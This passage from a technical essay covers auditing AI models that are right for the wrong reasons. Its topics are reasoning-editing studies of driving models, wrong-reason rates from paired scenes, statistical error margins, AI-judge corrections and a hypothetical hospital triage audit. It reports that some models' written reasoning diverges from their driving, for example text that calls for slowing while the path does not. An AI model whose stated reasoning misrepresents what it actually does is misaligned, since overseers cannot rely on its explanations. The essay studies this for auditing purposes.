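Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and edited the written reasoning of four driving models: Alpamayo-1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. Some edits changed the decision, for example from nudging right around a truck to nudging left. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. They used paraphrases as controls.

For Alpamayo-1.5, the most effective edit moved the path by an average of 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the edit's effect was about 19% as large. AutoVLA and ORION responded about five times as strongly to missing or meaningless text as to a changed decision. They seem to depend on having some text in that position, whatever it contains.

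Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. But blanking every camera is a drastic change, so an edit to the reasoning that has a fifth of its effect is not negligible. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a stronger effect on empty simulated roads. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text about a car ahead that wasn't there, the model travelled 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own reasoning. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same method, which left its planned paths identical. They regard the size of the effect as an upper limit, because the simulator's unfamiliar graphics may have made the model depend more on text.

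Replacing ORION's reasoning also changed its paths, but the meaning of the text had little effect. A passage that made the car slow down worked just as well with its words shuffled, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's written decisions matched its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. The text and the path were probably both responses to the same images, so their agreement doesn't show that one caused the other.

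The same caution applies to a simpler check by Manalu and colleagues, who compared each stated direction with the side on which the path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the Alpamayo models, the direction stated in the reasoning predicted which side the car's path ended on no better than chance. This may be partly because their reasoning often describes a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around a truck still ends up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's high score could arise because its text and its path both follow the driving instruction it receives.

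Alpamayo-1.5 responds to its reasoning more than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in the older model, and Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three edits that changed the decision. After its initial training, Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning that rewarded outputs whose reasoning and path agreed, and both groups point to this as the explanation. They may be right, but Nguyen and colleagues also report that the newer model has a stronger language component and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

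### Ignoring the reasoning and ignoring the hazard

A path can be safe even if it doesn't follow the model's written reasoning. If a model writes "the road is clear" when a pedestrian is in the way, following the text would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 and repeatedly inserting an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the inserted text, it still stopped for a car blocking the lane, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers, that internal reasoning people can't read may still help a car avoid collisions.

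A path that ignores a hazard is unsafe whatever the model wrote. In most of the scenes where Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the reasoning of both Alpamayo-1.5 and the newer Alpamayo 2 changed to call for slowing or stopping for the pedestrian, but most paths didn't slow the car enough. A reader who saw only the text would have thought the car was responding properly. Both models still collided in most scenes after the researchers inserted an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

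An auditor should therefore report the two results separately. The first shows whether people can rely on the text to explain the car's behaviour. The second bears directly on whether the car is safe, and it also applies to models that write no reasoning.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, approached both questions through training. They trained several versions of a small vision-language model on about 50,000 driving examples, withholding different inputs, and scored them out of 100:

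| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and vehicle data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no vehicle data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version given vehicle data (the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal) but no images or reasoning did as well as the full one, even in closed-loop tests, where the model keeps driving in simulation. Such tests therefore aren't enough to expose this shortcut if the scenes contain too few hazards that the model must see to avoid.

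The blind version, like the text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions, shows what a model could exploit but not whether the full version exploits it. To test the full version, Song and colleagues gave it images from a contradictory scene, and its scores hardly changed. In a version with further training, adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the end of the path by an average of 5.9 m, more than twice the error that would result from treating the false speed as real.

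### Asking causal questions

Another approach is to ask a model what matters in a scene and compare its answers with its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about real scenes from nuScenes. The questions distinguish between objects that affect the car now (a green light), objects that could soon affect it (a pedestrian beside a crossing), and objects that are merely visible (a parked van). Some ask what the car would do if the scene were different. For 1,000 of these hypothetical changes, the benchmark also provides a path the car could reasonably take.

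The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. A score below chance may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, since the researchers marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no relation to path error on the original scenes (a correlation of −0.1). The model with the most accurate paths, UniDrive-VLA, came seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish this, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether a particular model uses its causal knowledge when it plans. That would require checking whether the model drives better in scenes where it answers the questions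 correctly.

The hypothetical paths come closer to testing this, and most models did badly on them. Some kept to their original path, while others swerved wildly or stopped by default. However, the change appears only in the question, so a model may be told that the light is red while its cameras show green. A model that kept to its original path could have been relying on its cameras, which is often the right policy. The reference paths are also synthetic. The researchers checked that these paths avoid collisions and stay on the road, but a safe path that differs from the reference still counts as an error. The benchmark is therefore better at finding gaps in a model's causal knowledge than at measuring how often the model drives correctly for a bad reason.

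### From paired scenes to a rate

Paired scenes can provide that measurement. The auditor starts with scenes the model handles correctly, changes each one so that the correct action is different, and counts how many of the altered twins it gets wrong:

wrong-reason rate = (pairs with the original handled correctly and the twin handled wrongly) ÷ (pairs with the original handled correctly).

The reasoning is that if a model carries on along a clear road, and would also have carried on with a stopped car in the way, then the clear road was not its reason for carrying on. The closed-loop results from Cercola and colleagues give three versions of this rate for Alpamayo-1.5:

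| Change to the scene | Originals handled without a collision | Twins with a collision | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle added | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Car ahead stops, all scenes | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| Car ahead stops, braking required | 24 | 13 | 54% |

The second and third rows come from the same test. The 42% includes 14 scenes in which the model did not have to brake for the stopped car, for example because its usual path already went around the car. Those scenes can't show whether the model would have braked if necessary, so the 54% is more informative. All three rates are based on few scenes.

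The auditor needs the result for each pair, not just the two totals, as with GPT-5's scores with and without images. The auditor can't calculate a wrong-reason rate from the 2.5% and 58.1% in the single-path tests because they come from different scenes.

A model that gets a twin wrong hasn't always ignored the hazard. In the scenes that required braking, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed down, but not enough, so some of its failures are better described as weak braking than as decisions made for the wrong reason. The auditor can separate these cases by measuring how far the path moved. In the study by Theodoridis and colleagues, for instance, 34.9% of AutoVLA's paths shifted by less than 5 cm on average after a pedestrian appeared, which is hard to call a reaction.

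Two controls are necessary. The first is to run the unchanged scene twice, which shows how often the outcome changes by chance. Cercola and colleagues did this and found no shift comparable to the effect of the added vehicle. The second is to place the same object beside the road, where the car should not brake for it. Without this second control, a model that brakes for every pedestrian in view would get a perfect score.

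The rate also depends on which hazards the auditor chooses. Moving every obstacle from 30 m to 12 m ahead would probably raise it even if the model stayed the same. Cercola and colleagues therefore present their simulations as a way to isolate the fault, not as an estimate of how often it would cause a crash. An auditor who wants a rate for a particular city would have to match the hazards, distances and speeds to what cars meet there, and leave out any twin in which full braking could not have prevented the collision.

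## Turning test results into a rate with an error margin

Physicians found flaws behind 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers, or 35.5%. A different set of 169 answers or different graders would have given a somewhat different figure, so anyone who reports a wrong-reason rate should say how far it could plausibly be from the true rate.

### Choosing which outputs to test

A simple random sample of the correct outputs may contain very few of the most dangerous cases. If 500 of a model's 10,000 correct outputs concern possible heart attacks, a sample of 400 will include only about 20 of them.

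To avoid this, the auditor can sort the outputs into groups before anyone reads the rationales, sample the rare groups more heavily, and then weight each group by its true size:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of all correct outputs × share of its sampled outputs with a bad reason).

Suppose the auditor samples 200 routine cases and 200 possible heart attacks, and finds bad reasons behind 20 of the routine outputs (10%) and 60 of the others (30%). Pooling them gives 80 out of 400, or 20%, which is too high because possible heart attacks make up half the sample but only 5% of all cases. Weighting each group by its share of all cases gives 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%, or 11%.

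Compared with a simple random sample of 400, oversampling narrows the margin of error for possible heart attacks from about 20 percentage points either way to 6, but widens the margin for the overall rate from 3 points to 4.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate by making each group's sample proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. In this example, it would give possible heart attacks only about 30 of the 400 places. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that such methods can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and recommends a minimum quota for each. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) shows that equal samples are the better default if the measure gives a rare class as much total weight as the common one.

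The auditor should also fix the sample sizes in advance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that used early results to decide where to collect more labels, then pooled all the labels. The procedure's 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Putting an interval around the rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of outputs. This formula works badly when only a few flawed outputs are found. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 2 of 154 correct solutions had an error that undermined the argument, and the formula gives an interval from −0.5% to 3.1% for that rate.

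Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. If an audit finds no cases, the interval's width is zero, as though the rate were known exactly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, meaning that the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The difference from the textbook method is that the standard error comes from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the limits gives

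[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For the GPT-4V figure from Jin and colleagues, 60 out of 169, the interval is about 29% to 43%. For 2 out of 154, it is about 0.4% to 4.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 280 to one in 22. Neither interval accounts for grading mistakes, so the real uncertainty about the GPT-4V figure is wider.

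When an audit of *n* outputs finds no bad reasons, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for the true rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no bad reasons is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An audit that finds no bad reasons in 60 outputs therefore gives an upper limit of about 5%, and an auditor who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 outputs with none.

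### Several outputs on one case

These formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Three answers to the same question usually aren't, and neither are outputs for several X-rays from one patient or several moments from one drive.

Suppose an auditor runs a model three times on each of 100 cases, and all 300 outputs are correct, but 60 have bad reasons. Treating the outputs as independent gives an interval of 16% to 25% for the rate of bad reasons. But if the three runs on each case always have either all good or all bad reasons, the auditor has only 100 independent observations, and the interval should be 13% to 29%.

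Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers everything between these extremes:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*x*ᵢ − *p*)(*x*ⱼ − *p*) over pairs of outputs from the same case.

Here *x* is 1 for an output with a bad reason and 0 otherwise, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Pairs that match tend to increase the variance. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error, which Miller found was three times the ordinary standard error on a benchmark with many questions about each passage.

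Another method is to resample whole cases at random, keeping each case's outputs together, and measure how much the rate varies. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports that resampling whole groups of related trials made intervals a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals that ignored the grouping. Yeadon and colleagues resampled questions for their main results because they had three solutions to each of 79 questions. If the three solutions to each question gave no more information than one, the upper limit for their 1.3% rate would rise from 4.6% to about 7%.

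Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few cases. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. The simplest solution is to audit one randomly chosen correct output per case and weight each case by its number of correct outputs.

### Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes

The share of outputs that an AI judge flags is not the share that are unsound. If *r* is the true share, the judge correctly flags *r* × sensitivity of all outputs. It also wrongly flags (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity) of them. Adding the two gives

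flagged share = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *r* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 25% of outputs, with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90. The corrected rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 30%. If specificity is really 0.85, the rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or 22%. At 0.75, false alarms would account for all the flags, and the estimate would be zero. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 only raises the estimate from 30% to 33%.

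Specificity matters more than sensitivity because most of the outputs are sound. Auditors can easily neglect it when validating a judge because they tend to concentrate on collecting flawed examples. If the judge passes 36 of 40 sound outputs, its specificity could be anywhere from 77% to 96%, which puts the corrected rate between 5% and 38% even if the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly. If it passes 360 of 400, the corrected rate is between 25% and 33%.

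The full interval has to allow for uncertainty in the flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance, which in the terms used here is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)².

The judge flags a share *f* of *n* outputs. Its sensitivity is *s* and its specificity is *t*, and the validation set has *m*₁ flawed outputs and *m*₀ sound ones. In the example, the variance is lowest when the validation set has about 1.4 sound outputs for every flawed one. If the true rate were 10% with the same judge, the best ratio would be between five and six sound outputs for every flawed one.

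An auditor can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers redrew both accuracy rates at random 10,000 times, resampled the papers as well, and applied the correction each time.

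The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking it before trusting any correction, because a small J magnifies every error. In the physics study, judges working without the reference answer had an average J of about 0.17 on correct answers. At that level, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of nearly six points in the corrected rate.

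Fiedler also found that J can depend on which model's answers the judge grades. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Applying one model's validation results to both could even make the less accurate model look better. The judge therefore needs to be validated again for each new model it grades.

### Combining many judge labels with a few expert grades

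Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. Experts grade a random subset of the outputs, the judge grades all of them, and the auditor uses the subset to measure the judge's average error:

estimated rate = judge's flagged share on the other outputs + (experts' flawed share in the subset − judge's flagged share in the subset).

Suppose the judge flags 25% of 2,000 outputs that no expert has read. On another 200, experts find 29% flawed and the judge flags 24%. The judge's rate is 5 points too low on those 200, so the estimate is 25% + 5%, or 30%. This correction works even if the auditor doesn't know why the judge makes mistakes, as long as the 200 were chosen at random.

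A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little influence:

estimated rate = experts' flawed share in the subset + weight × (judge's flagged share on the other outputs − judge's flagged share in the subset).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for each method. The table applies them to a judge with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90 when the true rate is 30%. The last row uses the reweighting formula for sampled groups.

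| Method, with 200 expert grades | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with 2,000 more outputs graded by the judge | ±10.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference, same data | ±6.3 |
| PPI++, same data | ±5.5 |
| Experts grade 50 flagged and 150 passed outputs, then the auditor reweights | ±5.5 |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is much less precise than using the expert grades alone. It uses those grades only to measure the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on a benchmark of human preferences, where none of seven real judges was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human grading alone.

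They still prefer Rogan-Gladen when the expert-graded outputs have a different flaw rate from the rest, for example because they come from an earlier audit. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, while Rogan-Gladen remains valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Fiedler's results make that assumption risky. An auditor who can have experts grade a random sample of the current model's outputs should do so, and Rogan-Gladen then offers little advantage.

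The method in the table's last row needs no new mathematics, because it treats the outputs the judge flagged and those it passed as two groups to sample from. Liu and colleagues recommend a version that sorts outputs into bands by the judge's score. In their main comparisons, which used ten bands, adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

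How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and the experts'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of expert grades to which the combined data are equivalent:

effective number = expert grades ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − expert grades ÷ all outputs)].

In the example, ρ² is 0.28 and the effective number is 268, so 2,000 judge labels add as much information as about 68 extra expert grades. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. Kim (2026) calculates in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that with a higher ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged outputs, 65 expert grades are as informative as 200 without a judge.

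Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades, which is too few for rare flaws. If 5% of outputs are unsound, a random sample of 30 has about a one in five chance of containing none. Two of Arawjo's other rules apply to any audit. Auditors should not adjust the judge's prompt using the outputs they will later use to correct its results, and they should make that correction even when the judge agrees closely with experts. In one simulation, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

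### Results from different tests

Suppose three tests are run on an X-ray model's correct answers. The model can give 38% of them without the image, removing a suspect cue reverses 5% of them after subtracting the effect of a control edit, and doctors reject 15% of the rationales. The average is 19%, but that isn't the rate of any failure. Adding a fourth test with a result of 0% would lower the average to 14.5% without any change in the model.

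Each result should have its own line in the report, with its definition, sample size and interval. Some of them also set limits on a particular failure:

- A model that ignored the image should give the same answer without it. The 38% is therefore an upper limit on answers that ignored the image, if the model doesn't refuse or change its approach when the image is missing. It sets no limit on shortcuts within the image.
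- The 5% is a lower limit on answers that depend on shortcuts of any kind, because the auditor tested only one cue. Sampling error still applies, and doctors must agree that the cue is a bad reason.
- The 15% sets no limit on shortcuts, since the rationales may not be faithful.

The share of outputs with at least one of two problems must lie between the larger of the two rates and their sum, so between 15% and 20% of the answers depended on the cue, had an unsound rationale, or both. If the tests cover the same outputs, the auditor can often narrow this range by counting how many have both problems.

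### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a model that reads a nurse's note and the patient's vital signs, assigns one of five urgency levels, and writes a rationale. A panel of doctors has confirmed that 10,000 of the model's past decisions, each for a different patient, were correct. The hospital worries that the model relies on whether patients came by ambulance, which could endanger people who walk in with a heart attack. Before testing, the hospital defines a decision as made for a bad reason if it depends on how the patient arrived.

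Of the 10,000 decisions, 9,000 are routine and 1,000 concern possible heart attacks, strokes or sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). The auditors sample 300 routine decisions and 200 dangerous ones. They swap "ambulance" and "walked in" in each note, and doctors confirm that the correct level stays the same. As a control, the auditors change the registration desk number. They also rerun each case without the vital signs, and two doctors grade every rationale.

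| Result | Routine (300) | Dangerous (200) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed with the arrival edit | 45 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 16.0% |
| Decision changed with the control edit | 12 (4%) | 10 (5%) | 4.1% |
| Difference | 11% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Unsound rationale | 24 (8%) | 40 (20%) | 9.2% |
| Same decision without vital signs | 174 (58%) | 60 (30%) | 55.2% |

The wrong-reason rate is the 11.9% difference, with an interval from 8% to 16%. Because the two edits were made to the same cases, the auditors need to know how many decisions changed under both edits to calculate the interval. This happened in 6 routine cases and 5 dangerous ones.

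Using the doctors' grades alone, the auditors estimate that 9.2% of rationales are unsound, with an interval of 6.4% to 12.0%. An AI judge then grades all 10,000 rationales. It flags 11% of all routine rationales and 10% of those in the sample, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few flawed ones. The auditors multiply this one-point difference by a weight of 0.6 and add the result to the routine rate, raising it from 8% to 8.6%. The judge flags 17% of all dangerous cases and 19% of those in the sample, so with a weight of 0.7, that rate falls from 20% to 18.6%. The new overall estimate is 0.9 × 8.6% + 0.1 × 18.6%, or 9.6%, with an interval of 7.4% to 11.8%.

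The hospital could report the results like this:

> We estimate that 12% of the model's correct triage decisions (95% interval 8% to 16%) depended on whether the patient came by ambulance. For possible heart attacks, strokes and sepsis, the figure was 20% (14% to 26%). We tested no other shortcuts, so total reliance on them may be higher. Using doctors' grades combined with an AI judge's, we estimate that 9.6% of rationales were unsound (7.4% to 11.8%). Between 12% and 22% of decisions had at least one of these problems, before allowing for sampling error. The model made the same decision without vital signs in 55% of cases (50% to 60%), which may be reasonable where the nurse's note was sufficient. We sampled 500 of 10,000 correct decisions, one per patient, and weighted the results to match the full set. Two doctors graded each sampled rationale and settled disagreements by discussion.

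## Using the rate in a deployment decision

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two X-ray models that are each right 90% of the time. The wrong-reason rate helps it forecast how well each model will do when the patients, equipment or working routine changes. A correct answer based on the lung itself should usually stay correct at a new site, but one based on a chest drain will stay correct only where the drain still predicts the diagnosis.

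### A simple forecast

Let *A* be the accuracy in testing and *w* the wrong-reason rate. After the change, a share *s* of the correct answers with good reasons stay correct, and a share *k* of those with bad reasons. Then

retained accuracy = *A* × [(1 − *w*)*s* + *wk*].

If *A* is 90%, *w* is 25%, *s* is 98% and *k* is 60%, a model tested on 1,000 cases gets 900 right, 675 for good reasons and 225 for bad ones. After the change, about 662 of the 675 and 135 of the 225 stay correct, so accuracy falls to about 80%. If *w* were 5%, accuracy would fall only to about 86%.

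The accuracy lost because of wrong reasons is *A* × *w* × (*s* − *k*). Halving either the wrong-reason rate, *w*, or the gap between *s* and *k* therefore halves the loss. In the table, *A* is fixed at 90% and *s* at 98%.

| Wrong-reason rate | *k* = 95% | *k* = 60% | *k* = 30% | *k* = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| 25% | 88% | 80% | 73% | 66% |

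In the first column, the wrong-reason rate hardly matters because the shortcut works almost as well at the new site as at the old one.

Unlike *w*, *k* depends mostly on where the hospital uses the model. The skin-lesion device that Winkler and colleagues tested correctly classified 84% of harmless moles without surgical ink and 46% with it. In a clinic that marks three in ten moles at random before photographing them, the device should correctly classify about 73% of harmless moles.

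If a perturbation test has shown which answers depend on a cue, *k* is roughly the share of those cases in which the cue would still indicate the correct answer at the new site. An auditor can estimate *k* from a few hundred of the site's records with confirmed diagnoses before anyone installs the model.

Results from another hospital are a poor substitute for local ones. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes a model that grades surgeons' skill and explains its grades. The study compared surgeons operating on prostates of different sizes. At one hospital, the explanations were more reliable for one group than for the other (0.54 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect). At a second there was no difference, and at a third the difference was reversed (0.58 against 0.63). The study measured explanations and did not track correct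 answers from site to site, but a bias that reverses between hospitals is a reason not to use another site's *k*.

The formula leaves out wrong answers that would become correct in deployment. The ink-only model from the opening example got 940 of 1,000 photographs right. At a clinic where nobody marks lesions, it would lose 180 of those correct answers, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 76%. The actual accuracy would be 80%, because 40 false alarms caused by ink would also disappear. Adding (1 − *A*)*g* to the formula, where *g* is the share of errors that become correct, accounts for this gain.

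The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. In this example, all 180 of the lost correct answers are missed cancers. A hospital should therefore run the forecast separately for sick and healthy patients, which would show sensitivity falling from 90% to zero.

### Outcomes or reasons?

Researchers disagree about whether a hospital should care about a model's reasons at all, if the model does well in thorough tests.

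Those who think outcomes are enough point out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, a hospital that uses a less accurate model because nobody can explain the more accurate one will miss diagnoses it could have made. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more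 direct way to make models safe.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts some of these criticisms but replies that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. Two arguments support looking at reasons. One is that outcome tests can't cover rare situations. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a test on 2,000 patients will include about two of them. Showing that the model fails in fewer than 5% of such cases takes about 60 of them without a failure, which means testing about 60,000 patients unless the tester seeks out the rare cases. The other is that clinicians act on the reasons they see as well as on the answer, so a less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

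A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, *k* for those patients would have been close to zero.

Defenders of outcome testing reply that the predictions were right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use them for a different decision, for which nobody had tested the model. This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody noticing that the decision is different. In this case, researchers noticed because a simpler, easy-to-read model trained on the same data had learned the same rule about asthma.

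Grote takes a position between the two in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it stops people from knowing whether a model will generalise, or stops clinicians and models from making good decisions together. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. A perturbation test measures outcomes on altered cases and needs no explanation from the model, so someone who cares only about outcomes can accept a wrong-reason rate measured that way. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether explanations help the people who read them, and researchers have run experiments on that.

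### Whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model

Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read descriptions and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

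Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, which is a shortcut as we use the term here.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that an unbiased model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps explained its output. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference (after rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little, but they restored at most part of the lost accuracy.

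In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour explains that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray is useful only to someone who knows that the model should have relied on a different part. The trial used written cases, so clinicians treating real patients might have been more careful, or busier and less careful.

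Most later studies test something easier. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, though the second increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit from explanations, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people trust the AI more would always appear to help.

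Written reasoning may work better than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians reading radiology cases. Some had no AI advice, and the others received a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The physicians who saw the reasoning were the most accurate on average, but this doesn't show that they caught the cases where the reasoning was bad. If the model was usually right, persuasive reasoning could raise average accuracy even while making physicians less accurate when the model was wrong.

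*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a better design. The researchers shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's insulin doses, had experts check that the results made no clinical sense, and showed them to doctors without warning. They did this for only ten cases, too few to estimate how often doctors are misled. A hospital could run the same test with more cases before it relies on its staff to catch bad reasons. It would include cases where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and count how many of these errors clinicians correct with and without seeing the AI's reasons.

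### Which end of the interval to use

In the hypothetical triage audit, 20% of the model's correct decisions about possible heart attacks, strokes and sepsis depended on whether the patient came by ambulance, with an interval from 14% to 26%. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on these patients, *s* is 98%, and a second hospital estimates *k* at 60% because more of its seriously ill patients walk in. The model's predicted accuracy at the second hospital is 81% if the wrong-reason rate is 20%, and 79% if it is 26%.

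If the hospital has decided in advance that it needs at least 80%, the model passes at the midpoint of the interval but fails at the upper end, and the hospital should go by the upper end. A hospital that accepts every model whose midpoint just passes will be wrong about half the time, and patients will bear the consequences. For the same reason, the hospital should use the lower end of the interval for *k*, though combining both extremes is more cautious than a 95% standard requires. A larger audit would narrow the interval, so a developer with a good model has a reason to pay for one.

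The upper end protects only against sampling error. It doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody tested.

The 80% minimum also needs a justification, and the natural baseline is how well patients would be triaged without the model. If the second hospital's nurses correctly triage 70% of these patients on their own, rejecting a model that would probably get at least 79% right could lead to avoidable deaths. If the nurses already get 85% right, there is little reason to use the model.

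### Five ways to act on the result

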